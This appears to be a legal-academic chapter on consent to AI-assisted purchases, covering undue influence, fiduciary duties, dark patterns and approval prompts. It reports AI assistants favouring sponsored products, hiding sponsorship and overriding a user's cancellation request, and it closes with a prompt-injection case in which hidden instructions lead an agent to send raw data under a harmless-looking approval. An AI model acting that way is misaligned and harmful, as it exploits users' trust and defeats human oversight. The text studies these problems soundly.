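The solicitor does not have to approve of the deal. If he thinks it unwise, he should tell his client why, but she may go ahead anyway. He should refuse to act only if someone is very obviously doing her a grave wrong.

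This procedure mostly improves the wife's understanding, which by Lord Nicholls's account is not enough to make her free. Lord Bingham expected it to remove almost all risk that a husband had misled his wife, but only to reduce the risk that he had coerced her. In the phone experiment by Sommers and Bohns, telling students that they could refuse made little difference. A private meeting with an adviser may well do more, since it is a much bigger change than a sentence on a form, but a wife who is afraid of her husband still has to go home to him afterwards.

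The UK Supreme Court widened the lender's duty in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025). Catherine Waller-Edwards owned her home outright and had substantial savings, but she was emotionally vulnerable when she began a relationship with a Mr Bishop. He persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was building. In 2013 the couple remortgaged that house for £384,000. The bank understood that most of the loan would pay off an existing mortgage and buy a property to rent out. It also required Mr Bishop to use £39,500 to clear his own car loan and credit card.

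The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with three lower courts, which had held that the bank had no reason to take precautions because the loan as a whole looked like joint borrowing. A lender must now follow the *Etridge* steps whenever it can see that more than a trivial part of a couple's loan will pay off the debts of only one of them. In this case, that part was about a tenth of the loan. The court reasoned that this part carried the same risk of undue influence whether or not a larger joint loan came with it, and that lenders need a clear rule because they can't judge the risk in each relationship.

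Neither case imposes a duty on an insurer that sells a policy through an AI assistant, because no one is guaranteeing another person's debt. But the trigger is easy to adapt. It could be the insurer paying a commission to the assistant's owner, which the insurer would know about even though it can't tell how much a customer relies on the assistant.

### Influence from a system with no interests

Lord Nicholls described the typical abuser as someone who puts his own interests before those of the person who trusts him. An AI assistant gains nothing when a customer buys an expensive policy, so it may seem unable to abuse anyone's trust.

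Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, note that courts generally apply the doctrine of undue influence to influence between humans. They also describe AI systems as not sentient and as pursuing purposes that humans define. This second point suggests that the doctrine could still apply to the deployer, the company that puts the assistant into use, because it has its own interests and chooses the assistant's purpose. If a company wins a customer's trust through a human adviser and uses it to sell her a bad product, it can't defend itself by showing that the adviser earned no commission. There seems to be no good reason to treat the company differently when the adviser is software.

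Cases are harder when nobody planned the influence. Suppose a company trains its assistant to increase renewals, and the assistant comes to steer lonely customers toward expensive policies because they seldom object. No one at the company knows. English judges have differed on how much wrongdoing undue influence requires. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Cotton said that when a court presumes influence from a relationship, it intervenes on grounds of public policy, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. On that approach, the company's ignorance is no defense. Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence means misused influence, so a customer might have to show that the company did something improper. She could argue that it was improper to train a system to sell to people who trust it and then not check how it made the sales. That argument looks strong to the extent that the company kept the profits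 and was the only party able to check.

If an assistant recommends a poor policy to a user and the assistant's deployer gains nothing, the user has received bad advice, and negligence is a more natural claim than undue influence.

### Making deployers loyal

The doctrine of undue influence helps a customer only after she has agreed to something, but fiduciary law can apply earlier. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal duty to put another person's interests first in some area of that person's affairs.

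More than a decade ago, the American scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" for their users. The idea never took hold in law. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks (2026) argues that this is because it was applied to the wrong target. A social network has no defined task to perform for its users, who do not really delegate anything to it or depend on it as they would on a doctor. AI systems that companies market as advisers, therapists or companions do encourage this kind of reliance.

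Marks would impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on the deployers of such systems. Loyalty would rule out self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance. Care would require competence suited to what the company built the system to do, and confidentiality would restrict what the deployer does with users' secrets. Whether the duties apply would depend on how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation and how people actually rely on it. A deployer could not escape the duties through its standard terms. Marks thinks courts can start imposing these duties now, without new legislation, because they have long identified fiduciary relationships case by case.

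This would help the woman in the example a great deal. She would not have to show that her purchase called for explanation, because the company would already have owed her a duty not to use its position as her adviser to sell her its own policy.

Lina Khan and David Pozen argued against the earlier proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), in part because directors' duties to shareholders conflict with loyalty to users when a company makes its money from those users. The same conflict could arise for an AI company that depends on commissions. Marks responds to the earlier failure by explaining why AI advisers are better candidates, but this doesn't remove the conflict. Law firms manage it, though they mostly charge the client directly.

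The test is also uncertain, because a company would have to predict how a court would weigh its marketing, its design and its users' habits. In *Waller-Edwards*, the judges rejected a test of fact and degree because lenders could not apply it reliably. Fiduciary law also generally allows a conflict of interest if the client gives informed consent. Marks would not let companies put this consent in boilerplate, but a company could ask for it on a separate screen, and many users would probably click through that too.

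### Two accounts of manipulation

Philosophers discuss much of this as manipulation, which many place between rational persuasion and coercion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception to avoid that process. But a seller can also manipulate people who know all the facts, so philosophers have looked for broader definitions.

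An influential 2019 account by Daniel Susser and colleagues defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, thinks this leaves out cases in which people may know full well how they are being influenced, as when an estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing to make a house feel homely, or a subscription service makes canceling so tiresome that customers give up. The definition also includes too much, since hidden mental processes shape many ordinary decisions that nobody would call manipulated. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if influence stops being manipulation once people notice it, companies can tell users to be more alert and leave their own conduct unchanged.

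Klenk prefers to define manipulation by indifference to reasons. On this account, influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer did not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. The definition suits AI because it doesn't require anyone to intend a trick. If a video site picks the next video because it will hold the viewer's attention, the choice counts as manipulative even if no employee thought about that viewer.

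This account has its own difficulty with harmless cases. A job applicant who wears a suit to make a good impression seems to be indifferent in Klenk's sense, but hardly anyone would call that manipulation. A company might also use accurate comparisons only because they sell the most policies. Its customers would get good reasons even though the company doesn't care whether they do.

The two accounts differ on what would fix the insurance case. If the assistant prominently states that its owner sells the policy, the influence is no longer hidden, but on Klenk's account the assistant is still manipulative if it chooses its words only because they produce sales. Klenk's view is closer to *Etridge*, where a wife's full understanding did not settle whether her husband had misused her trust.

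### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act draws on both ideas. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if they materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The distortion does not have to be the objective. Article 5 separately prohibits systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, where significant harm is likely.

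The harm condition excludes many cases. A customer who pays somewhat too much for a sound insurance policy has probably not suffered significant harm, while one who loses her flood cover might have. The Act's preamble also states that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative.

Banning a technique doesn't settle whether a resulting contract is valid. Faraoni points out in *AI-enabled manipulative techniques* that the Act does not apply in the UK and that people will sign contracts under AI manipulation whether or not it is banned. Courts will have to decide these cases under ordinary contract law.

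### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue before and after chatting with an AI or a human. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a test where people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7.

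The AI's advantage apparently came from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very bad at noticing which claims were false. So the AI persuaded people largely by giving them what looked like reasons. This fits Simon's description of persuasion only if people can inspect the reasons, and it is hard to inspect 37 of them in about fifteen minutes.

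When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on those who responded had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for consent than for politics, because a contract signed in the first 15 minutes remains in force after the effect fades.

Covert influence has looked much weaker in politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose. After eight weeks it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues more generally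 that the large effects found in experiments have not shown up in the real world.

Shopping is different because the customer raises the subject herself and asks for a recommendation. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalog as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

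| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

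Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, as in the political experiment, but its rate was still nearly double the search engine's. The small drop that followed the warning and labels was not statistically significant. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, similarly found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports more promising results for brief warnings, so the wording of the warning or the topic may matter.

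Most participants who had wanted to keep their free book still wanted to after Salvi and colleagues told them about the sponsorship. A free book is a small matter, and people would probably be more careful with home insurance. But the result is a problem for a company that plans to rely on a sponsorship label, because many people who see the label will follow the recommendation anyway.

It is also unclear how much of this influence depends on trust. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which every participant chatted with an AI but some believed it was a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. A user who stops objecting for that reason has not entrusted her affairs to the assistant, so a court looking for trust and confidence might not find them.

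### Companions and dependence

Companion apps, which people use as friends or romantic partners, come closer to the relationships in the undue influence cases. Similar relationships can form with general assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments or take over decisions that depend on her values.

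Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort the user's picture of reality, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Some users told the assistant that it knew better than they did, or asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others later regretted sending messages it had written for them.

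These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a likely minimum because people seldom come back to report a regret. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not see dependence that builds up over months. The figures show that some users defer to an assistant to a degree that would worry a court if a financial adviser profited from it. They don't show undue influence in the legal sense, since nothing suggests that Anthropic used this deference to sell these users anything.

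Users also gave the worrying conversations higher approval ratings than average. A company that uses approval ratings to train its models or judge its products may therefore encourage dependence without meaning to.

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI companions supported isolated people and, in some cases, eased students' suicidal thoughts. The paper argues against both removing warmth from every chatbot and protecting only listed groups such as children and the elderly. Someone who isn't vulnerable now may become so after a divorce or a diagnosis. Waller-Edwards had her own house and savings when she met Mr Bishop, so few such lists would have included her. English law is already flexible on this point, because Lord Nicholls refused to limit undue influence to a fixed set of relationships.

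Suppose a widower talks to a companion app every evening. When he tries to cancel his subscription, the app replies that it will be lonely without him, and he upgrades to a lifetime plan for £900. *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (Lachman, 2026) lists guilt and the fear of missing out among chatbots' emotional tactics. The widower depends on the app, and £900 is a lot to pay for something he was about to give up, so he could probably make the company explain the sale. The company would struggle to do so if it had kept the message because it reduced cancellations.

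### An assistant that recommends its owner's insurance

In the example at the start of this section, the woman would first have to prove that she relied on the assistant to manage her finances. Two years of records showing that she accepted nearly all its suggestions would help, as would advertising that called it "your personal financial adviser". Her case would be weak if she had used a chatbot on an insurer's website, because people expect an insurer to recommend its own policies. Lord Nicholls noted that even a bank's relationship with its customer does not normally involve enough trust for such a claim.

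She would then have to show that the purchase calls for explanation. Buying insurance doesn't in itself, since most homeowners do it. But ordinary motives wouldn't easily explain why she paid £480 a year if the assistant could have found her the same cover elsewhere for £300, especially if she had asked it to cut her costs.

The company would now need evidence that it treated her fairly. It might show that its policy pays claims faster. Unlike a human adviser, it could also run the same conversation many times with its own financial interest removed to see whether the assistant still recommends the policy. If the recommendation changes, or if the assistant had instructions to favor the company's products, the company will struggle to explain the sale.

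If the company told her that it owns the insurer, that would count in its favor, but probably not for much if she never saw the cheaper price. It would be better to show her both prices and say plainly that she can choose either. Paying a solicitor to advise on a £480 policy would not be worth the money, but the assistant could offer to send her details to a comparison service that its owner neither runs nor earns money from. A second chatbot from the same company would be a poor substitute. The House of Lords let a husband's solicitor advise his wife as well, but only because the solicitor owed his duties to her alone while advising her. The second chatbot's owner would have made no such commitment.

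If she won, she could undo the purchase and get back at least part of what she paid. But few people would go to court over £180, so a company that overcharged a million trusting customers by that amount might never have to explain itself unless a regulator or a group claim forced it to.

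## Choosing among options that an AI has selected

A company that controls which policies a customer sees can steer her purchase even if she doesn't much trust its assistant. Suppose the woman in the insurance example asks the company's assistant for the cheapest home policy that covers floods. Forty policies cover floods, and the cheapest costs £400 a year. The assistant shows her three others, at £520, £560 and £610. It describes all three accurately, doesn't hurry her and lets her leave without buying. She picks the £520 policy because it is the cheapest on the list, and pays 30% more than she needed to.

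Her reasoning was sound, but she could not have avoided paying the extra £120 by comparing the three policies more carefully, because the assistant had left out every policy under £520.

### How control of the menu works

Leaving out an option is an effective way to steer a choice because people rarely notice the absence of an option they have never heard of. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the agent's owner has a deal with that seller. The price is under her limit, so she would see nothing suspicious on the receipt.

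An assistant can even leave the user only one option. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), participants wanted an assistant to write a cancellation letter. For some, the assistant relied on earlier exchanges and wrote a letter asking for a suspension instead, and 75% of this group sent it. Eleven of those who sent it still said they wanted to cancel. The others may have changed their minds or settled for the letter they were given. When the assistant openly resisted the request, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent followed their instructions.

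Other methods leave every option available. The order of a list affects what people choose because many stop reading early. Many people also do nothing, which leaves them with the default, the option that takes effect unless they choose another. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) that when an American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, participation rose from 49% to 86%, although employees were as free to stay out as they had been to join.

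A decoy is an option that few people want but that makes another look better. Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational* (2008) describes a magazine that offered a web subscription for $59, a print subscription for $125 and both for $125. None of the 100 students he asked chose print alone. When he took that option away, the share who chose the combined subscription fell from 84% to 32%. The £560 and £610 policies could similarly make the £520 policy look like a bargain.

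A designer can also make refusing harder than accepting, for example by showing a large "Buy now" button and putting "No thanks" two screens away. Designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make are called dark patterns. *Dark patterns in online shopping* describes earlier research that found almost 2,000 of them.

### What the experiments have found

The usual benchmark is an experiment by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, whose results Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy regulator. They offered Americans an identity theft protection plan that participants believed was real. The control group could accept or decline. A mild dark pattern labelled acceptance as recommended and added a step to refusing. An aggressive one made people who refused go through several more screens.

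Acceptance rose from 11% in the control group to 26% with the mild pattern and 42% with the aggressive one. If we count everyone who abandoned the experiment as refusing, the last two figures fall to 25% and 37%. The mild pattern may be more useful to a company, because it more than doubled acceptance without provoking the anger that the aggressive one did. It also worked better on people with less education.

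More recently, in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models the role of a flight-booking assistant whose owner earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favor those airlines but did not require it. Given a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored one more than half the time. They did so more often for users who seemed well off (64%) than for users who seemed poor (49%).

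In another test, users asked models to book a particular flight, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights' prices, times or stops. But when models brought up the sponsored flight, they didn't mention the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Misrepresentation law would offer most of these users little help unless a court treated the silence as a half-truth.

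The exact percentages need some caution. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation in *Just Ask for a Table* and found three hidden errors in their own setup, each of which had shifted a reported rate by tens of percentage points. They also found that when users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models. But those models had been given both flights. A table comparing only the policies at £520, £560 and £610 would not have helped the woman.

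An assistant can also include an option but give it so little attention that few people will choose it. In the book-shopping experiment described earlier, Salvi and colleagues found that chatbots instructed to persuade wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one. The chatbots also added warnings and caveats to the unsponsored books. These caveats and flat descriptions of the alternatives were the two tactics most strongly associated with sales of the sponsored book, ahead of praise for it. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the sales.

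Sellers may be able to influence which options an AI assistant shows without paying the assistant's owner. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites tests in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and wording produced large and predictable shifts in what AI shopping agents chose. It also cites a study in which changing only a product's title could get AI recommenders to show it more often. An option may therefore be missing because of someone who profits from its absence, even if nobody at the assistant's company intended to leave it out.

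There is less evidence from real shops. Owens and Law (2026) report in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't. Owens and Law treat this as a warning, but people with longer shopping lists may be more likely to use an assistant.

### What the woman authorized

The woman agreed to buy the £520 policy. If the insurer had no part in making the shortlist, it can probably hold her to the contract. Whether she also authorized the way the assistant chose the three policies depends on why the assistant left out the £400 one.

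**(a) The omission was random.** Suppose a bug made the assistant draw three of the forty policies at random. The £400 policy had a 7.5% chance of appearing. She had authorized a search for the cheapest suitable policy, and the assistant didn't carry one out. She can complain about bad work, much as she could if a human broker had been careless. If she had asked only to see a few examples, she would have little to complain about.

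**(b) She asked for the filter.** Suppose she had said she wanted an insurer she could phone at any hour, and the £400 insurer handles claims only through an app. She authorized the assistant to leave that policy out, even though she never learned which policies her filter removed. A good assistant would still tell her that the phone line was costing her £120 a year, because she set the filter without knowing its price.

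**(c) The assistant left out a policy because it paid no commission.** Suppose the three insurers on the list pay the company that owns the assistant 20% of the premium, and the £400 insurer pays nothing. The company earns £104 from her purchase. She authorized a search for a cheap policy, but the company limited the list to policies that paid it commission. Her consent to this selection is at most nominal, because she didn't know about it. The company can truthfully report that she chose the £520 policy over two others, but it can't present this as evidence that she preferred it to policies that weren't on the list.

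In practice, it may be hard to tell a filter she asked for from one that serves the company. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that an assistant can steer people through the questions it asks. If the insurers that pay commission all have phone lines, the assistant can ask, "Would you like to be able to phone your insurer at any hour?" She truthfully says yes. The software that makes the final selection may have no data on commissions and may apply her stated wishes exactly. The log will then record the filter as her request, but she might never have cared about phone lines if the assistant had asked first about price.

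*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* tests this with simulated shoppers. The results show why an auditor needs to examine the questions as well as the ranking, but not how often real companies do this or how much real people lose.

### How the law treats agreement obtained by design

California's privacy law takes the firmest position, stating that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". A dark pattern is an interface with "the substantial effect" of subverting or impairing a person's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Enforcement Advisory No. 2024-02* (2024) stresses that an interface is judged by its effect, whatever its designer intended. The state's regulations also require "symmetry in choice", so the more private option can't take longer or be harder to select. For example, a prompt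 can pair "yes" with "no" but not with "ask me later".

If the woman's assistant asked to sell her claims history and offered only "yes" and "ask me later", her eventual yes would probably not count as consent in California. But California's rule covers permission to use personal information, so it would not undo her purchase of the £520 policy.

Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, forbids online platforms to design or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. As in California, bad intent isn't necessary, because *DSA Recital 67* describes dark patterns as distorting choices "either on purpose or in effect".

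Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and a stand-alone assistant may not be one. It also excludes practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers, and the directive covers most selling to consumers. Article 25 does not specify what happens to an agreement that a user made through a forbidden design. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, argues that a pushy interface can support a finding of fraud under national contract law, which might release the user from the agreement.

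The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more useful when a menu leaves out options. It treats omitting material information as misleading if this is likely to make the average consumer make a decision she would not otherwise have made. It also bans search results that conceal payments for a higher ranking, and a shortlist ranked by undisclosed commission looks similar. Consumers harmed by an unfair practice can seek compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract.

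A new law may soon replace the directive. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would move the directive's substance into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty specific duties, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal would ban tricks such as false claims that a product has almost sold out, The Brussels Times reports in *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The European Parliament and national governments have not yet taken positions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

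A British case about car loans closely resembles a shortlist from an AI that earns commission on the options it presents. Marcus Johnson, one of the customers in the UK Supreme Court case *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), bought a car on credit arranged by the dealer. The dealer's paperwork suggested that the dealer would compare loans from a chosen group of lenders and put forward whichever suited Johnson best. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it listed 22 lenders, with FirstRand Bank in 11th place. In fact, FirstRand had a right of first refusal and paid the dealer a commission equal to 25% of the amount Johnson borrowed.

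The UK Supreme Court held that the dealer did not owe Johnson a duty of loyalty. The dealer was obviously trying to sell a car, and offering to find a good loan is different from promising to put the customer first. But the court found the relationship between Johnson and the lender unfair under consumer credit law, mainly because of the size of the hidden commission and the false impression about the panel. The court counted Johnson's failure to read the documents against him but gave it limited weight, because he was commercially unsophisticated and the relevant statements were not prominent.

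He received the commission, with interest. The woman could not use this law for an ordinary insurance purchase, but the remedy would suit her case. She would keep her policy, and the company would pay her the £104 it earned from the hidden selection, which would cover most of her £120 loss.

### Whether any menu can be neutral

A company might defend its shortlist by saying that it had to show her something. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses a similar premise to defend nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. In *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), he argues that anyone who offers options must put them in some order and decide what happens if people do nothing. These decisions affect what people choose, whether or not anyone intends them to. Every possible menu therefore influences people, so it makes no sense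 to object to one merely for doing so. CERRE's *Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (2024), a report from a European think tank, starts from the same premise and notes that many design choices help users.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't justify any particular set of options, because influence that nobody can avoid can still help or hinder what the chooser is trying to do. A waiter has to mention some dish first, but it doesn't have to be the one the kitchen wants to get rid of. Similarly, the assistant could not have shown forty policies in a short message, but it could have shown the three cheapest.

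Sunstein largely accepts this. In *Nudge* (2008), he and the economist Richard Thaler defend steering that makes people better off by their own judgment. Automatic pension enrollment meets that standard if most new employees want to save but haven't got around to it. A commission-driven shortlist fails it because the woman wanted to spend as little as possible.

Faithfulness is harder to judge when people don't know what they want. The students' preference between the $59 and $125 subscriptions depended on an option that none of them chose, so it is unclear which menu better reflected what they wanted. Someone looking for a holiday read may have no settled preference until an assistant starts making suggestions. We can still ask whether the assistant chose its questions and examples to find out what she would enjoy, but we can't check the result against a preference she already had.

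### Would the choice survive disclosure?

A simple test is whether the person would have made the same choice if she had known how the assistant selected the options. The table applies this test to the three versions of the case.

| Reason for the omission | What she would learn | Would she still pick the £520 policy? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Random | The assistant drew three of forty suitable policies at random | Probably not, because she would ask to see more |
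| (b) Her own filter | The assistant left out insurers without a phone line, as she asked | Probably |
| (c) Commission | The assistant showed only policies that pay its owner 20% | Probably not, if she understood what this meant |

The criterion gives the same result for the random and commission-driven lists, although a company profits at her expense only in the second case. It tests whether her choice is good evidence of what she wanted. Whether someone wronged her is a separate question that depends on why the list was bad.

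The answer also depends on how much the company discloses. If it told her about the £400 policy as well as the filter, she might give up the phone line to save £120, and then even her own filter would fail the criterion. That version of the criterion is too strict, because nearly every buyer could have found a better deal somewhere. It seems fairer to require the company to disclose the method and any large cost of a filter that the customer is unlikely to have expected.

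The experiment by Salvi and colleagues provides some evidence of how people respond to disclosure. Participants could keep their chosen book or take $1 instead, and they decided again after learning which books were sponsored and how the chatbot had promoted them. Roughly a third had kept the book the first time. Among people who had used a persuasive chatbot, that share fell by about 5 percentage points, so about one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up. In the search engine group, the share fell by only 1.2 points, which could have been chance.

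The drop was just as large among participants who had seen a warning and "Sponsored" labels throughout. Apparently they had not learned from the labels how the chatbot was trying to influence them, which was the information that mattered. A company that puts "may earn commission" under a shortlist has therefore not shown that its customers would stand by their choices after a full explanation.

Taken literally, the results suggest that most choices survive disclosure. But the alternative was a dollar, not another book, so we don't know how many people would have picked a different title from a neutral list. Learning about the sponsorship would also lead the woman to a better deal, whereas it didn't reveal one to the participants, because Salvi and colleagues had selected the sponsored books at random. People may also defend a choice they have already made, so disclosure after the purchase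 is a weak test.

A company could get better evidence by giving some customers a shortlist that ignores commission and comparing their purchases with other customers'. If those customers usually spend about £400 and the others spend about £520 for similar cover, the company has good reason to think that many customers would choose differently if they were told that commission had influenced their shortlist.

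## Approving what an AI agent proposes

The woman in the insurance example has picked her new policy, and her assistant now proposes to cancel the old one. Her screen shows a simple approval prompt, with the words "Cancel home policy?" above two buttons, "Approve" and "Deny". If she approves, this ought to be the best consent she gives all day, because the prompt concerns a single act, moments before it happens, while she can still stop it. The provider's terms, by contrast, covered years of acts that nobody had yet described.

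To decide well, she needs to know which policy the assistant will cancel, when her cover ends, what the cancellation costs and whether she can reverse it, but the prompt includes none of this. She may also have approved forty other requests that morning.

Most evidence about such prompts comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer. They work by issuing commands, lines of text that tell the computer what to do, and may ask for approval many times an hour.

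### How people respond to repeated requests

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for larger pieces of work.

Neither figure proves that users click without reading. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of requests. People may also reject plans more often because plans contain more to disagree with. To find out whether users are reading, researchers have to plant a request that users should refuse.

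In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed one approval prompt partway through each session to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so some may have assumed, like the students who signed up for NameDrop, that nothing they clicked would matter. Developers with a real customer database at risk would probably do better, but we don't know by how much. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. Having little to lose doesn't explain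 the decline over a session as well, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall.

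The agents may have started writing better code, which would make it sensible to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues did not measure quality directly. They think habit is the more likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This is weak evidence, since better code also needs fewer comments.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Among the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read anything.

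Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make oversight less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second system's routine requests use up the attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous one, though most people think this system is safer. Reviewers also find it hard to agree on which actions deserve attention. When reviewers labeled 125 agent actions by risk, they agreed only moderately (a score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

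### How much an approval tells us

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. The table compares a user who approves everything with three reviewers who each approve 98% of the safe requests but catch different shares of the dangerous ones.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests approved | Dangerous share of approved requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 9,900 | 1.00% |
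| Catches 5%, like the testers after 50 prompts | 95 | 9,702 | 0.97% |
| Catches 13.6%, like the testers overall | 86 | 9,702 | 0.88% |
| Catches 90% | 10 | 9,702 | 0.10% |

A request with a 1% chance of being dangerous still has about a 0.9% chance after someone like the testers approves it, and about a 0.1% chance after a careful reviewer does. If a company defends itself after a disaster by pointing out that the user approved the request, and she reviews like the testers, it is relying on an approval she would have given to 86 of every 100 dangerous requests.

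A company can't tell from the overall approval rate which sort of reviewer it has. The careful reviewer in the table approves 97.1% of all requests, and the one who resembles the testers approves 97.9%. To find out whether its users review requests carefully before approving them, the company has to test them with planted requests or check what happened afterward.

### What the prompt shows

People sometimes approve dangerous actions because the approval request doesn't contain the information they need. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv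 to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so she can't tell from the request that sending the file would break her instructions.

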